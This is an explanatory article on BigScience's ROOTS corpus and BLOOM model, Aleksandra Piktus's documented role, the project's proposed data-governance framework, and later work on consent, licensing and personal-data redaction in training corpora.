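# Aleksandra Piktus and BigScience: the ROOTS corpus, BLOOM and data governance

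## Aleksandra Piktus, BigScience and the record of authorship

Aleksandra Piktus is a research engineer in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In 2023 she was first author of a paper on the ROOTS Search Tool, a public search engine for the text used to train the language model BLOOM. BLOOM came out of BigScience, an open research workshop that began in May 2021 and was coordinated by Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. The workshop's members assembled ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages, trained BLOOM on it, and proposed rules for who should control language data on that scale. Piktus is not an author of the project's main papers on the corpus, the model or the rules.

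### Language models and their training corpora

A language model is a program that estimates how probable a stretch of text is. It treats the text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and estimates the probability of each token given those before it. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

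p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ is the first token, T is the number of tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". The model uses the same estimates to generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text.

The probabilities come from a training corpus, the body of text from which the model learns to predict the next piece. Early language models counted how often each short run of words occurred in the corpus, and they had no direct way to score a phrase that never occurred there. Current models use a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its predictions fit the corpus. The network can handle sentences that are not in the corpus, but its predictions are still based on the text its makers chose.

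For most of the history of corpus research, people could know which texts they had chosen. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the British National Corpus, 100 million words for which experts picked each text by hand and obtained copyright exemptions. Language models came to need far more text than this method could supply. BERT learned from 3.3 billion words, and the later Chinchilla from over 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022). Developers take most of that text from the web, collecting what is available rather than selecting it to represent anyone in particular.

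Much of the text used to train language models is by or about identifiable people. Jernite and colleagues distinguish "human-centric" data, meaning text that refers to a person or represents a person's ideas. Careless handling of such data can hurt people, so it matters whether the person consented, how the text portrays them and how that portrayal affects them. Models can also memorise passages and repeat them word for word, so private details or copyrighted pages may appear in their answers. The makers of BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train BERT, gathered it without the authors' permission and eventually took it down.

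Being absent from a corpus can also disadvantage people. As Piktus and colleagues recount, the developers of GPT-2 collected web pages shared by Reddit users, of whom 67% in the United States were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. A model trained on those pages is likely to serve other groups less well. People outside the developer's team cannot check any of this without access to the corpus. After the search tool opened ROOTS to the public, the software developer Simon Willison searched for his own name and reported "an interesting insight into what it knows about me" in *ROOTS search tool* (2023).

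### BigScience

BigScience began with a grant of computing time from GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer at the IDRIS computing centre. Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing founded the project and soon opened it to others. On BLOOM's model card, the information sheet published with the model, BigScience dated the project from May 2021 to May 2022 and named its funders as the French government, Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations.

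Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) write in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that BigScience's founders wanted an open, multilingual model comparable in scale to GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020, but with better documented and more representative training data. They cite the GPT-3 paper as a case where developers gave no details of how they processed their text. Le Scao and colleagues also complain that only wealthy organisations could pay to train such models, that most kept them private, and that most trained them mainly on English. By their account, EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, was the only non-corporate body outside China developing large language models before BigScience.

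The papers differ on how many people took part. In June 2022, Jernite and colleagues counted over 1,000 participants from 60 countries. Le Scao and colleagues report that over 1,200 people registered and received access to the project's communication channels, and that hundreds of them contributed directly to something the project released. They also report that 38 countries were represented, with the largest group from the United States. The two teams may have counted different things, since the figure of 38 comes straight after the sentence about direct contributors and could refer only to them.

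Participants organised themselves into 30 working groups, each with chairs, and the organisers encouraged people to join several. Most groups worked on some part of BLOOM, and a few studied evaluation or built datasets of specialised texts, such as biomedical and historical ones. Four groups shared the work on the corpus. A data governance group helped define the project's values and its approach to using and releasing data, a sourcing group oversaw collection and curation, a privacy group looked for personal information, and a group of legal scholars studied the laws of the jurisdictions involved. Members included linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as computer scientists.

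The members also wrote an ethical charter together, which commits them to inclusivity, diversity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. Le Scao and colleagues describe it as a guide to choices throughout the project. After the workshop, anyone who wanted the large initial part of ROOTS that BigScience released had to commit to the charter.

### BLOOM

BigScience launched BLOOM in July 2022, according to The Decoder's article *Dataset search engine aims to increase transparency of language models*. The model has 176 billion parameters and is a Transformer, the neural-network design that had become standard for language models. The article mistakenly applies the 176 billion figure to the text database, ROOTS, whose size is measured in terabytes. Anyone may download BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, which sets conditions on its use.

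BLOOM's performance was middling for its time. On HELM, a benchmark of English-language tasks, it was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 and less accurate than newer English-only models, including an improved GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, BLOOM solved 15.5% of problems on the first attempt. GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, solved 15.4%, and the largest tested version of Codex, which OpenAI had tuned on code, solved 28.8%.

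BLOOM's results in other languages depended on further training. Le Scao and colleagues found that, without worked examples, it scored close to chance on multilingual tests of whether one sentence follows from another and of what a pronoun refers to. They then tuned it on a multilingual collection of tasks with written instructions, and the resulting model, BLOOMZ, did much better on tasks it had not seen. They also tested how well BLOOM's internal representations captured grammar in 17 languages, and found the weakest results for Bengali, Wolof and Yoruba. They attribute the differences to how much text closely related languages supply.

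### The author lists

Four papers cover the governance proposal, the corpus, the model and the search tool.

| Paper | Published | Named authors | Piktus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance: Jernite and colleagues | June 2022 | 21 | Not an author |
| ROOTS: Laurençon and colleagues | 2022, later version 2023 | 54 | Not an author |
| BLOOM: Le Scao and colleagues | November 2022, revised June 2023 | Several hundred, in ten categories | Not an author in either version |
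| ROOTS Search Tool: Piktus and colleagues | July 2023 | 8 | First author, affiliated with Hugging Face and Sapienza University |

The BLOOM list is the strongest evidence because it credits many kinds of contribution. "Major contributors" are those who spent more than 20% of their time on BigScience or without whom BLOOM would not have happened, but the other nine categories include people who wrote or reviewed prompts, helped with the ethical charter or the licence, or belonged to a working group on applications. The "Dataset" category covers sourcing, organising and processing data, and includes everyone listed as an author on the governance and ROOTS papers. Piktus does not appear in any of the ten categories or among the other people thanked by name in the acknowledgements, many of whom were at French laboratories and companies.

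Unlike Piktus, all seven of her co-authors on the search tool (Christopher Akiki, Paulo Villegas, Hugo Laurençon, Gérard Dupont, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Anna Rogers) signed the ROOTS paper, and four of them also signed the governance paper. The tool was therefore largely the work of people who had built the corpus, but Piktus is its first author. In this field, first place usually goes to the person who did most of the work, and the names on the search-tool paper are not in alphabetical order.

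Someone could take part in BigScience without appearing on an author list. Over 1,200 people registered and only hundreds became authors, so most of those who joined the channels, attended meetings or offered advice do not appear in the papers. Absence from a list as broad as BLOOM's makes a substantial contribution by Piktus unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one.

Her employment in those years does not settle the matter. In December 2021, seven months into the workshop, *The Web Is Your Oyster* (Piktus, Petroni and colleagues, 2021) listed her affiliation as Facebook AI Research. Her earliest dated link to Hugging Face is an article on her profile there, dated 28 June 2022, announcing a service for evaluating models. By the end of September, she and other Hugging Face staff had co-written a paper on that service, *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues,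 2022).

*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, July 2022) makes the sequence less clear because it still lists her at Meta AI, the renamed Facebook laboratory. Researchers often list the employer they did the work for, even after they have left, so the overlap of a few weeks does not necessarily mean that she held two jobs at once. She probably changed jobs in the first half of 2022, when the workshop was in its last months or already over.

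BigScience was open to anyone, so Piktus could have taken part while working elsewhere. Timo Schick, one of her co-authors at Meta AI on the Wikipedia paper, is listed in BLOOM's "Dataset" category.

Piktus's Hugging Face profile shows that she belongs to three BigScience groups: BigScience Workshop, BigScience Catalogue Data and BigScience Data. Participants used the Catalogue Data group to gather sources for ROOTS, so her membership might suggest early involvement, but the memberships are undated. BigScience Data controls access to the full corpus, and researchers could still apply to join it in 2023.

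The profile also holds samples she made from the English part of ROOTS, including one with duplicates removed and one of repeated passages, alongside similar samples from other training corpora. She last updated them in November and December 2022, about six months after the workshop's official end. They are the earliest dated evidence that she worked with ROOTS text.

In an undated biography, Sapienza University of Rome describes Piktus as a doctoral student in data science and a research engineer at the AI company Cohere. According to the biography, she began her career as a software engineer at Facebook, where she worked on search and on reducing misinformation. A publication list on Coda also includes *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a paper about training language models with limited text. Seven of her eight co-authors on that paper were also credited on the BLOOM paper.

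## The framework proposed for governing language data

BigScience's data governance group wanted people to be able to contribute text to a shared collection without giving up control of it. Jernite and colleagues presented the group's plan in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They proposed a network of institutions in different countries that would hold language data under contract, with a Data Stewardship Organization (DSO) to coordinate them. Their case for the design rested on a set of values, existing law and the record of earlier data-sharing projects. Nobody had yet run such a network, so the paper offers no evidence of how well it would work.

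### The eight values

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination | Everyone has equal access to cultural resources and can use language technology without meeting prejudice |
| Autonomy, consent and contestation | People and communities have real control over whether public resources include their language data |
| Privacy | People control who can see information that identifies them |
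| Just rewards | People and communities share in the financial and social benefits of their language and data |
| Licensing and attribution | People have legal control over their data and their work |
| Local knowledge | Local values and circumstances take precedence in local decisions |
| Participation | The people involved can revise the values as their needs change |
| Beneficence | The other values are subject to a general rule of doing no harm |

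In the group's early drafts, consent meant that people who created a text, or whom it identified, agreed in advance to its use, knowing what that use would be. Contestation meant that people whose data was already in a dataset could ask its keepers to remove or anonymise it. The drafts also said that people should be able to find out fairly easily whether a dataset included them.

The concern for just rewards came especially from participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia. They warned that fully open data could become exploitative, with outsiders benefiting from a community's language while the community received nothing.

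An appendix describes how the group drew up its list of values. Three co-leads wrote most of the early planning documents. One of them then read the documents in date order, highlighting the values the writers had named and labelling those they had only implied. About ten people discussed the results, wrote definitions together and agreed on names, all within the project's first two months. The group later grew to more than 50, and newcomers learned the values when they joined.

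Jernite and colleagues also compared the list with human-rights documents, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and found support in them for non-discrimination, privacy and just rewards. They did not think this was enough, because human-rights law has mostly dealt with individuals and states, whereas language data also involves companies and communities, and because ideas of rights differ around the world. So they added local knowledge and participation.

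### Why existing arrangements fell short

Researchers already had several ways to share text, including central repositories such as the Linguistic Data Consortium. These repositories keep datasets unchanged for years, so everyone downloads the same version and can compare results fairly. But the organisation in charge decides alone how others may use the data, and the people the text describes usually cannot see or challenge those decisions.

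Public dataset hubs, including the one run by Jernite's employer, Hugging Face, let anyone upload a dataset. Uploaders must work out whether sharing the data is legal, often without the necessary expertise, and hubs have difficulty enforcing the rules. Jernite and colleagues concluded that hubs could help standardise documentation but could not provide the oversight they wanted.

Open-data projects often recreate datasets that companies have kept private. For example, C4, the web text used to train the T5 language model, was unavailable for almost two years until the Allen Institute for AI rebuilt and released it, allowing outsiders to study it. However, a permanent public copy makes data hard to remove, and versions containing personal information may circulate for years after someone has corrected the original.

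The closest precedent was Wikimedia, the group of projects that includes Wikipedia. Its volunteers contribute material, its editors apply written policies that they constantly revise, and the Wikimedia Foundation supports them. Jernite and colleagues took from it the idea of dividing responsibility among many people who share rules and software, and they attributed much of its success to the community's ability to build its own tools. They wanted to avoid a problem with Wikimedia's licences, which limit contributors' say over later uses of their work and so conflict with the wishes of some Indigenous communities that fear exploitation of their knowledge.

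### Six roles and two agreements

The proposed network has six kinds of participant, and one organisation may fill several roles:

- **Rights-holders** have privacy, property or other rights in the data. They include authors, publishers and people whom a text identifies.
- **Providers** bring data into the network. A provider may own the data, as a newspaper owns its articles, or may have collected it from others.
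- **Hosts** store the data, prepare it and control access to it.
- **Modelers** use the data for research or to train models.
- **The DSO** gives all the others a place to negotiate, and supplies standard contracts and shared software.
- **Data helpers** advise the DSO. They include lawyers from each region and advocacy groups for people whom the technology affects.

Jernite and colleagues wanted hosts in many countries. A host close to its providers is more likely to share their language, customs and law, which makes it easier to judge a removal request. Some hosts would also need a particular legal status, such as non-profit status, to benefit from research exceptions in copyright law.

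The network relies on two binding agreements, neither of which the DSO signs. A provider and a host agree on how the host may serve and distribute the data, and on what rights each has in products derived from it. The host and a modeler then agree on permitted uses and on whether the modeler may pass the data on.

The agreements work by contractual flow-down, in which each recipient must pass on the restrictions it received and may add its own. For example, if a provider allows only research use, the host must put that condition in its agreement with the modeler.

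### A removal request from start to finish

Suppose a Portuguese newspaper offers its archive for training language models. It owns the copyright in the articles, so it is both a rights-holder and the provider. The people in its stories may also be rights-holders, because they have privacy rights. The newspaper's signed agreement with the host, a university library in Lisbon, allows only non-commercial research. The library removes phone numbers and email addresses and stores the cleaned text.

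In January a Canadian laboratory asks to use the archive. Its agreement with the library repeats the non-commercial condition, forbids the laboratory to share the text with anyone else and requires it to collect a fresh copy every three months. The laboratory downloads the archive and trains a model.

In February a woman finds that the archive contains an article about her arrest that doesn't mention her later acquittal. She asks the library to remove it. The library decides, under the law that applies to it, that her request is legitimate, and deletes the article from both the original and the cleaned collection.

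The laboratory keeps its January copy until April, when it replaces it with the new version, which lacks the article. It could have kept using the January text indefinitely if it had no duty to collect fresh copies. Without the ban on onward copying, it could also have given the archive to laboratories that had no agreement with the library, and the library would have had no way to reach them. Even with both rules, the article can remain in use for up to three months after the library deletes it.

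The model is a harder problem because the article has already influenced its parameters. It may have memorised the woman's name and the story of her arrest, and deleting the text from the library's servers does not change the model. Jernite and colleagues want the network to reduce the risk of memorisation when it shares data, but they offer no method for removing an article's influence after training.

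### The draft agreement

A second appendix contains version 0.1 of a standard agreement between providers and hosts. If the newspaper decides to withdraw its whole archive, it must give reasons, 60 days' notice and a chance to negotiate new terms. After termination, both sides have 14 days to stop using the data for the agreed purposes, and must then delete it. Termination does not affect "derived work" already completed, which the draft defines as any artefact created with the data. This would include the laboratory's model.

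The draft has no separate procedure for a request like the woman's. A host that learns of a claim about the data must tell the provider and stop using the data until they resolve the matter, but the draft does not specify who decides or how quickly.

Providers can choose how widely a host may distribute their data. They can forbid public release, require users to sign a non-dissemination agreement, or allow access only through a system that checks who users are and keeps copies up to date. They can also allow public release under a Creative Commons licence, but anyone may then copy and share the text, so providers lose the control that the removal process depends on.

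Other parts of the draft are unfinished. The draft describes the provider's permission as irrevocable and perpetual, yet lets either side end the agreement. One clause refers to a section on governing law that does not exist, which is a serious gap in a contract meant for use across borders. Disputes would go first to a process run by the BigScience community, whose organised work had ended the month before the conference.

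### Conflicts within the design

Removal conflicts with exact reproducibility. A laboratory that downloads the Portuguese archive in April, after text has been removed, cannot repeat the January experiment on identical data. Jernite and colleagues accept that researchers need some ability to replicate experiments, but say that this need must be understood in the context of people's right to contest the use of their data. In effect, they give removal priority. This is reasonable for personal information, but researchers would lose the stable datasets that make central repositories useful.

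Custom licences are hard to combine. The library might hold one archive that only non-profit bodies may use and another that anyone may use for research. A modeler who wants both must satisfy both sets of conditions, and with hundreds of sources the combined conditions would be hard to work out. Jernite and colleagues propose a standard licence for providers who want one, and a DSO classification of other licences with rules for combining them. CLARIN, a European network for language resources, already used a narrower classification for non-commercial data. Jernite and colleagues did not publish the DSO's categories or show that the rules could handle a corpus as large as ROOTS.

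Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that standards can also favour the people who write them. They respond by making the values open to revision and by letting communities use their own licences, citing one that Māori groups developed to keep control of their data. The DSO would include representatives of every role, but the paper does not explain who would choose them, how they would settle disagreements or who would pay for their work. About ten people wrote the initial values, so the influence of anyone who joined later would depend on these details.

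### What became of the proposal

BigScience did not fully establish the international organisation before it trained BLOOM. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, explain that the supercomputer's schedule set the deadline for the corpus. The rules for handling data should have come before the search for sources, but the groups had to do much of this work at the same time.

BigScience remained an informal collaboration because its organisers decided that creating a legal entity would take too long. Informality made it easier for many volunteers to join, but it left the project without money for expenses such as licence fees. BigScience also could not act as a host under its own draft agreement, which required a host to be a legal entity. Members did apply part of the plan by asking some providers for permission to use their text.

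Among later projects, BigCode, which trained models to write computer code, came closest to the framework in practice. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow announced it in September 2022. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), which Jernite co-authored, describes how the project managed The Stack, a 6.4-terabyte collection of openly licensed code. Anyone who downloaded the collection had to agree to keep it up to date and to impose the same terms on anyone who received a copy. These terms are versions of the fresh-copy rule and flow-down, although BigCode allowed users to pass copies on.

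BigCode also gave programmers a tool for checking whether the collection included their code and asking for its removal. *SantaCoder* (2023), a report on BigCode's first model, records nine requests by the end of October 2022, which led the project to remove 138 code repositories. By the time BigCode prepared the data for its larger StarCoder model, 44 people had opted out.

Those numbers do not show that everyone else consented, because some of them may never have heard of the collection. Some people who opted out told BigCode that it should have asked permission first. Hughes and colleagues also found that removal could fail when another programmer had copied the code into a different repository. They describe removing information from a trained model as an open technical problem.

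BigCode was much narrower than the DSO. Two companies led its steering committee, and it dealt mainly with code from one website, GitHub. It therefore tested some of the proposed rules for removal, but not the international network of hosts or the shared control.

No organisation is known to have adopted the full design. Researchers have continued to draw on the paper, for example in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024), which discusses collective governance of a choral singing dataset. Newer institutions also support shared language data. The acknowledgements in *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper describing a large open training corpus, credit the Current AI initiative and a European alliance for language technologies, but do not link either to the DSO.

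### The European Union's training-content summary

The European Union has since made disclosure compulsory through Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act, which requires companies and others that supply general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission published the required form in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*.

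Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that providers must describe public and private datasets, web pages they collected, user data and synthetic data, as well as steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027.

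The summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, but it does not provide the control that Jernite and colleagues wanted. The woman in the example might learn that a company had trained on newspaper archives, but not whether it had used the article about her. A company that had licensed the archive would have to disclose relatively little about it. The summary also does not require anyone to collect a fresh copy after a removal. However, the law binds the providers it covers whether or not they agree to it, while the DSO's agreements would bind only those who chose to sign.

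Compliance was poor at first. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only four documents that their publishers identified as public summaries, and none came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the four, Hugging Face's summary for its small language model SmolLM3, received a B+ for both transparency and usefulness.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026, five days after the EU's AI Office gained power to enforce the duty, the AI Accountability Lab reported 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and estimated that 20 models still lacked one. Most grades were around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No company had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them, and few explained how they kept up with requests from people exercising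 their rights.

Some of the vagueness comes from the template itself. Open Future, a European policy organisation that had proposed a more detailed version, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office accepted broad ranges instead of precise figures for dataset size and composition. The AI Office has begun to use its new powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

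## Consent, provenance and personal information in the making of ROOTS

BigScience's members assembled ROOTS while they were still working out the rules for handling it. They described their work in two papers, one on the corpus by Laurençon and colleagues and one on BLOOM by Le Scao and colleagues. These first-hand accounts are good evidence of which texts they used, what they did to them and why. The faults they admit are especially credible because admitting them did not benefit the project.

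The accounts are weaker evidence of how well each step worked. The teams explain how they removed personal information but do not estimate how much they missed. They also cannot show how BLOOM would have turned out if trained on different text, because BigScience trained the full model only once.

### From sources to corpus

The sourcing group began with a catalogue in which volunteers described useful sources in their own languages. Much of this work took place at hackathons that BigScience ran with Masakhane (a network of African language researchers), Machine Learning Tokyo and LatinX in AI. The volunteers recorded 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Other participants listed Arabic datasets in a separate repository called Masader.

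BigScience took copies of websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of visiting the sites itself. It used 18 snapshots from 2020 and 2021. The catalogue supplied 192 homepages and participants proposed another 456 websites, making 614 domains after duplicates were removed. Common Crawl had nothing from 48 of them and no usable web pages from another 27, so BigScience obtained text from 539. It then removed menus and repetitive pages, dropped every domain with less than 2 megabytes of text left, and kept 147 website datasets.

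Computer code came from a copy of GitHub on Google's BigQuery service. The last component was OSCAR, a multilingual corpus of Common Crawl text. BigScience used a version based on the February 2021 snapshot, for 13 languages. Its other sources had yielded 485 datasets after cleaning, and one OSCAR dataset for each language would bring the total to the final 498.

Participants chose the sources for 62% of ROOTS, measured in bytes, and the other 38% comes from OSCAR. English accounts for 30.0% of the corpus, Simplified Chinese 16.2%, French 12.9%, Spanish 10.9%, Portuguese 4.9%, Arabic 4.6% and code about 11%. The 22 African languages, out of 46 natural languages, together supply about 0.4 gigabytes, less than 0.03% of the total. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a novella.

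BigScience started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages on the advice of researchers who worked on those languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing.

Fluent speakers also set the filters for OSCAR. BigScience wanted to keep text "written by humans for humans" and to remove spam, leftover page code and text that machines had generated for search engines. One filter measured repetition. It split a document into overlapping runs of n characters and counted how often each run occurred. If the document had N different runs, the filter added up the k largest counts, where k is the square root of N rounded down, and divided by the sum of all the counts:

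repetition ratio = (sum of the k largest counts) / (sum of all counts)

Laurençon and colleagues give the example "ok_ok_good_ok" with n = 3. It contains 11 three-character runs, 9 of them different, so k is 3. The three largest counts are 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5, so the ratio is 5/11, or about 0.45. The filter discarded a document if its ratio exceeded the limit for its language. Together, the filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents, 17.2% of the English and 48.8% of the Bengali.

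To identify pornographic spam, contributors listed words used only in a sexual context, leaving out insults and words for race or sexual orientation. Le Scao and colleagues note that a cruder list had also removed from an earlier corpus text by LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English.

### Permission and the decision to use OSCAR

Le Scao and colleagues write that BigScience asked data providers for explicit permission whenever possible, but they do not say how many it asked or how many refused. They name two cases, S2ORC (a collection of academic papers managed by the Allen Institute for AI) and articles from the French newspaper *Le Monde*. A provider's permission is also different from an author's, since the Allen Institute could agree to the use of S2ORC but had not written the papers in it.

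For crawled text, Laurençon and colleagues concede that it was "next to impossible" to identify individual contributors and ask for their consent. They describe using Common Crawl as in tension with the project's values of consent and privacy. The problem extends beyond OSCAR's 38%, because the 539 websites also came from Common Crawl and much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another corpus of web pages. The 62% figure therefore measures how much of the text participants selected, and the share supplied with consent must be smaller.

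BigScience included OSCAR for two reasons. Earlier large models had relied heavily on Common Crawl, and BigScience thought leaving it out could invalidate comparisons between those models and BLOOM. The project also lacked about a third of the text it needed to make the best use of its computing time.

Comparability was a research aim, and a project that put consent first could have chosen differently. The shortage of chosen text was a harder constraint, but BigScience could have trained a smaller model or repeated the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 paper that Piktus co-wrote, later found that models learn almost as well from text repeated up to four times as from new text. Repeating the chosen sources about 1.6 times would have filled the gap. But BigScience did not have that result in early 2022, and repetition also makes models more likely to memorise the text.

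### Provenance and staged release

Large web corpora usually don't preserve a record of where each text came from. BigScience kept its sources separate until the last stages of processing, and stored each document in two fields, one for the text and one for information for tracing it to its origin. It also published a card describing each dataset. If *Le Monde* had withdrawn its permission, BigScience could have found the newspaper's articles without searching the whole corpus.

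Separate handling also helped the makers find mistakes. They built a tool that showed how each cleaning step changed a sample of documents. On one website, a step that deleted repeated lines had removed most of the journalism, because the site had changed its addresses and Common Crawl had saved the same articles twice. The pipeline kept 7 megabytes from the site in its first version, and 134 megabytes after the makers added a step to remove duplicate addresses first.

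Laurençon and colleagues report that a bug, not caught in time, had restricted the GitHub code in ROOTS to files under GPL licences. The GPL lets anyone use and modify a program, but people who distribute a modified version must normally do so under the same licence. BLOOM was therefore trained on an accidental selection of GitHub code, under terms that some later developers avoid. This would have been very hard to discover from the finished model alone. The makers of ROOTS also found that almost 32% of the code files were near-duplicates and that about 13% were configuration or test files.

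BigScience sorted the 498 datasets in ROOTS by their licences, their privacy risks and its agreements with the organisations that had supplied them, and concluded that it could distribute 223 of them. Researchers who needed the rest could apply through a form.

The 223 datasets are 45% of the components by number, but their share of the text may differ because components vary enormously in size. The English text is nearly three million times as large as all the Chitumbuka text. Releasing ten small Wikipedia editions would raise the count by ten while adding almost no text.

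### Redaction before training

BigScience removed personal information from OSCAR with regular expressions, which are formal descriptions of character patterns. An email address, for example, has some characters, an @ sign and a domain name. When a piece of text matched a pattern, the program replaced it with the name of its category. There were four categories:

- **KEY** covered phone numbers, credit card numbers and other long identifiers, but not years or simple numbers.
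- **EMAIL** covered email addresses.
- **USER** covered social media handles.
- **IP_ADDRESS** covered the numerical addresses of devices on the internet.

An invented line shows the effect:

In this invented example, redaction replaces the username, email address, phone number and IP address but leaves the person's name, job and location. "Maria Lopes, the nurse above the bakery on Rua Nova, is @mlopes99 or maria@example.org, phone 202-555-0142, last login 192.0.2.17" becomes "Maria Lopes, the nurse above the bakery on Rua Nova, is USER or EMAIL, phone KEY, last login IP_ADDRESS."

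Matching patterns of characters can remove a person's email address and phone number from a text, but it leaves their name, job and street. Names and occupations have no fixed pattern, so this method cannot find them. It can also remove harmless text, such as a product's serial number that looks like a phone number. Le Scao and colleagues accepted some errors of this kind in OSCAR because they considered it the component with the highest privacy risk.

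They describe this redaction only for OSCAR. The chosen websites came from the same archive and could contain the same kinds of information. People who later searched the finished corpus found personal data in it.

BigScience members had worked on a more ambitious tool, muliwai, meant to recognise names in over 100 languages. It used a neural network to mark the names in a sentence, then translated the sentence into another language, usually a well-resourced one such as English, and checked whether the marks remained. It then looked for names in the translation, translated the result back and matched it to the original. It treated agreement between the two languages as stronger evidence that it had found a name. It also had patterns for ages, street addresses and government identity numbers.

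This might have caught "Maria Lopes" and "Rua Nova". But running several neural networks over the whole corpus would have taken a lot of computing, and the makers had not been able to assess fully how the altered text would affect a language model. Their slot on the supercomputer was approaching, so they used the simpler patterns and released muliwai separately.

### Later attempts to train on permitted text

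Developers have since tested other kinds of permission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 8 terabytes, nearly five times the size of ROOTS. It includes only text that is in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Two of the paper's authors, Colin Raffel and Stella Biderman, were major contributors to BLOOM.

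This rule excluded text under non-commercial licences and most of the web. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a suitable Creative Commons mark, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, because a mark may apply only to a photograph on the page. They left out whole collections whose licence information they did not trust, including YouTube Commons and OpenAlex. They also avoided text generated by language models trained on unlicensed work.

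To measure how training only on openly licensed text affects performance, Kandpal and colleagues trained models of the same design on equal amounts of text from different corpora, including OSCAR. The model trained on the openly licensed Common Pile did best on MMLU and ARC, which test academic and scientific knowledge. It did significantly worse than the OSCAR model on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday common sense, probably because openly licensed collections have few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. OSCAR's unlicensed pages probably gave BLOOM some of this everyday material.

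At a larger scale, training only on openly licensed text reduced performance modestly. Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens from the Common Pile, beat models with similar training budgets on more than half of the tests and was particularly good at code. Qwen3 8B did better on most tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of licensing. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma 1.8B, a smaller model trained on the same collection, which outperformed the other open models of its size but not models trained on legally riskier text.

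These results weaken the case for training on unlicensed English web text. They do not show whether a multilingual model like BLOOM could do without such text, because the team removed text in other languages before training. The team also had material that BigScience lacked, including 470,000 hours of YouTube video transcribed with Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released after BLOOM.

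An open licence is also an imperfect form of consent. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that a person who chose one may never have considered language models. A licence does not address privacy either. The Common Pile includes American court decisions, which are in the public domain but describe real people, and the team redacted only email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

Apertus, a pair of multilingual models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, relies on opt-outs instead. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used web text in 1,811 languages. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should not visit. Most corpus builders follow only the instructions that were in place when the crawler visited. The Apertus team collected the files for the largest domains in January 2025. If a site blocked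 AI crawlers at that point, the team removed its pages from every year back to 2013.

The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. When the team could not obtain a website's file, they treated that as permission and kept the text. The decision therefore belonged to whoever ran the website, who might not have written any of the text on it.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how such filtering affects a model's performance. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the blocked sites and one without. The filtered model averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the unfiltered model 42.5%. This small lead comes from one test, Winogrande. Without it, the filtered model averaged 41.1% and the unfiltered model 41.4%, which is also a small difference.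 Removing 1,158 news publishers as well barely changed the result.

The filtered model did worse in narrower areas, namely recalling facts from tables and lists and resisting deliberately misleading claims. Further experiments also found a gap in medical knowledge. Fan and colleagues also found that opting out worked poorly for publishers. The share of documents containing a long passage that matched *The New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other websites had republished its articles.

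Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests, although they did not train an unfiltered version for comparison. During training, they also left out about 2% of tokens when adjusting the model's parameters, which makes it harder for the model to learn a passage word for word. In their tests this largely prevented verbatim recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. BLOOM's training had no such protection against failures of redaction. The Apertus team's redaction was no more thorough than BigScience's, since it covered email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers and was not applied to code or mathematics.

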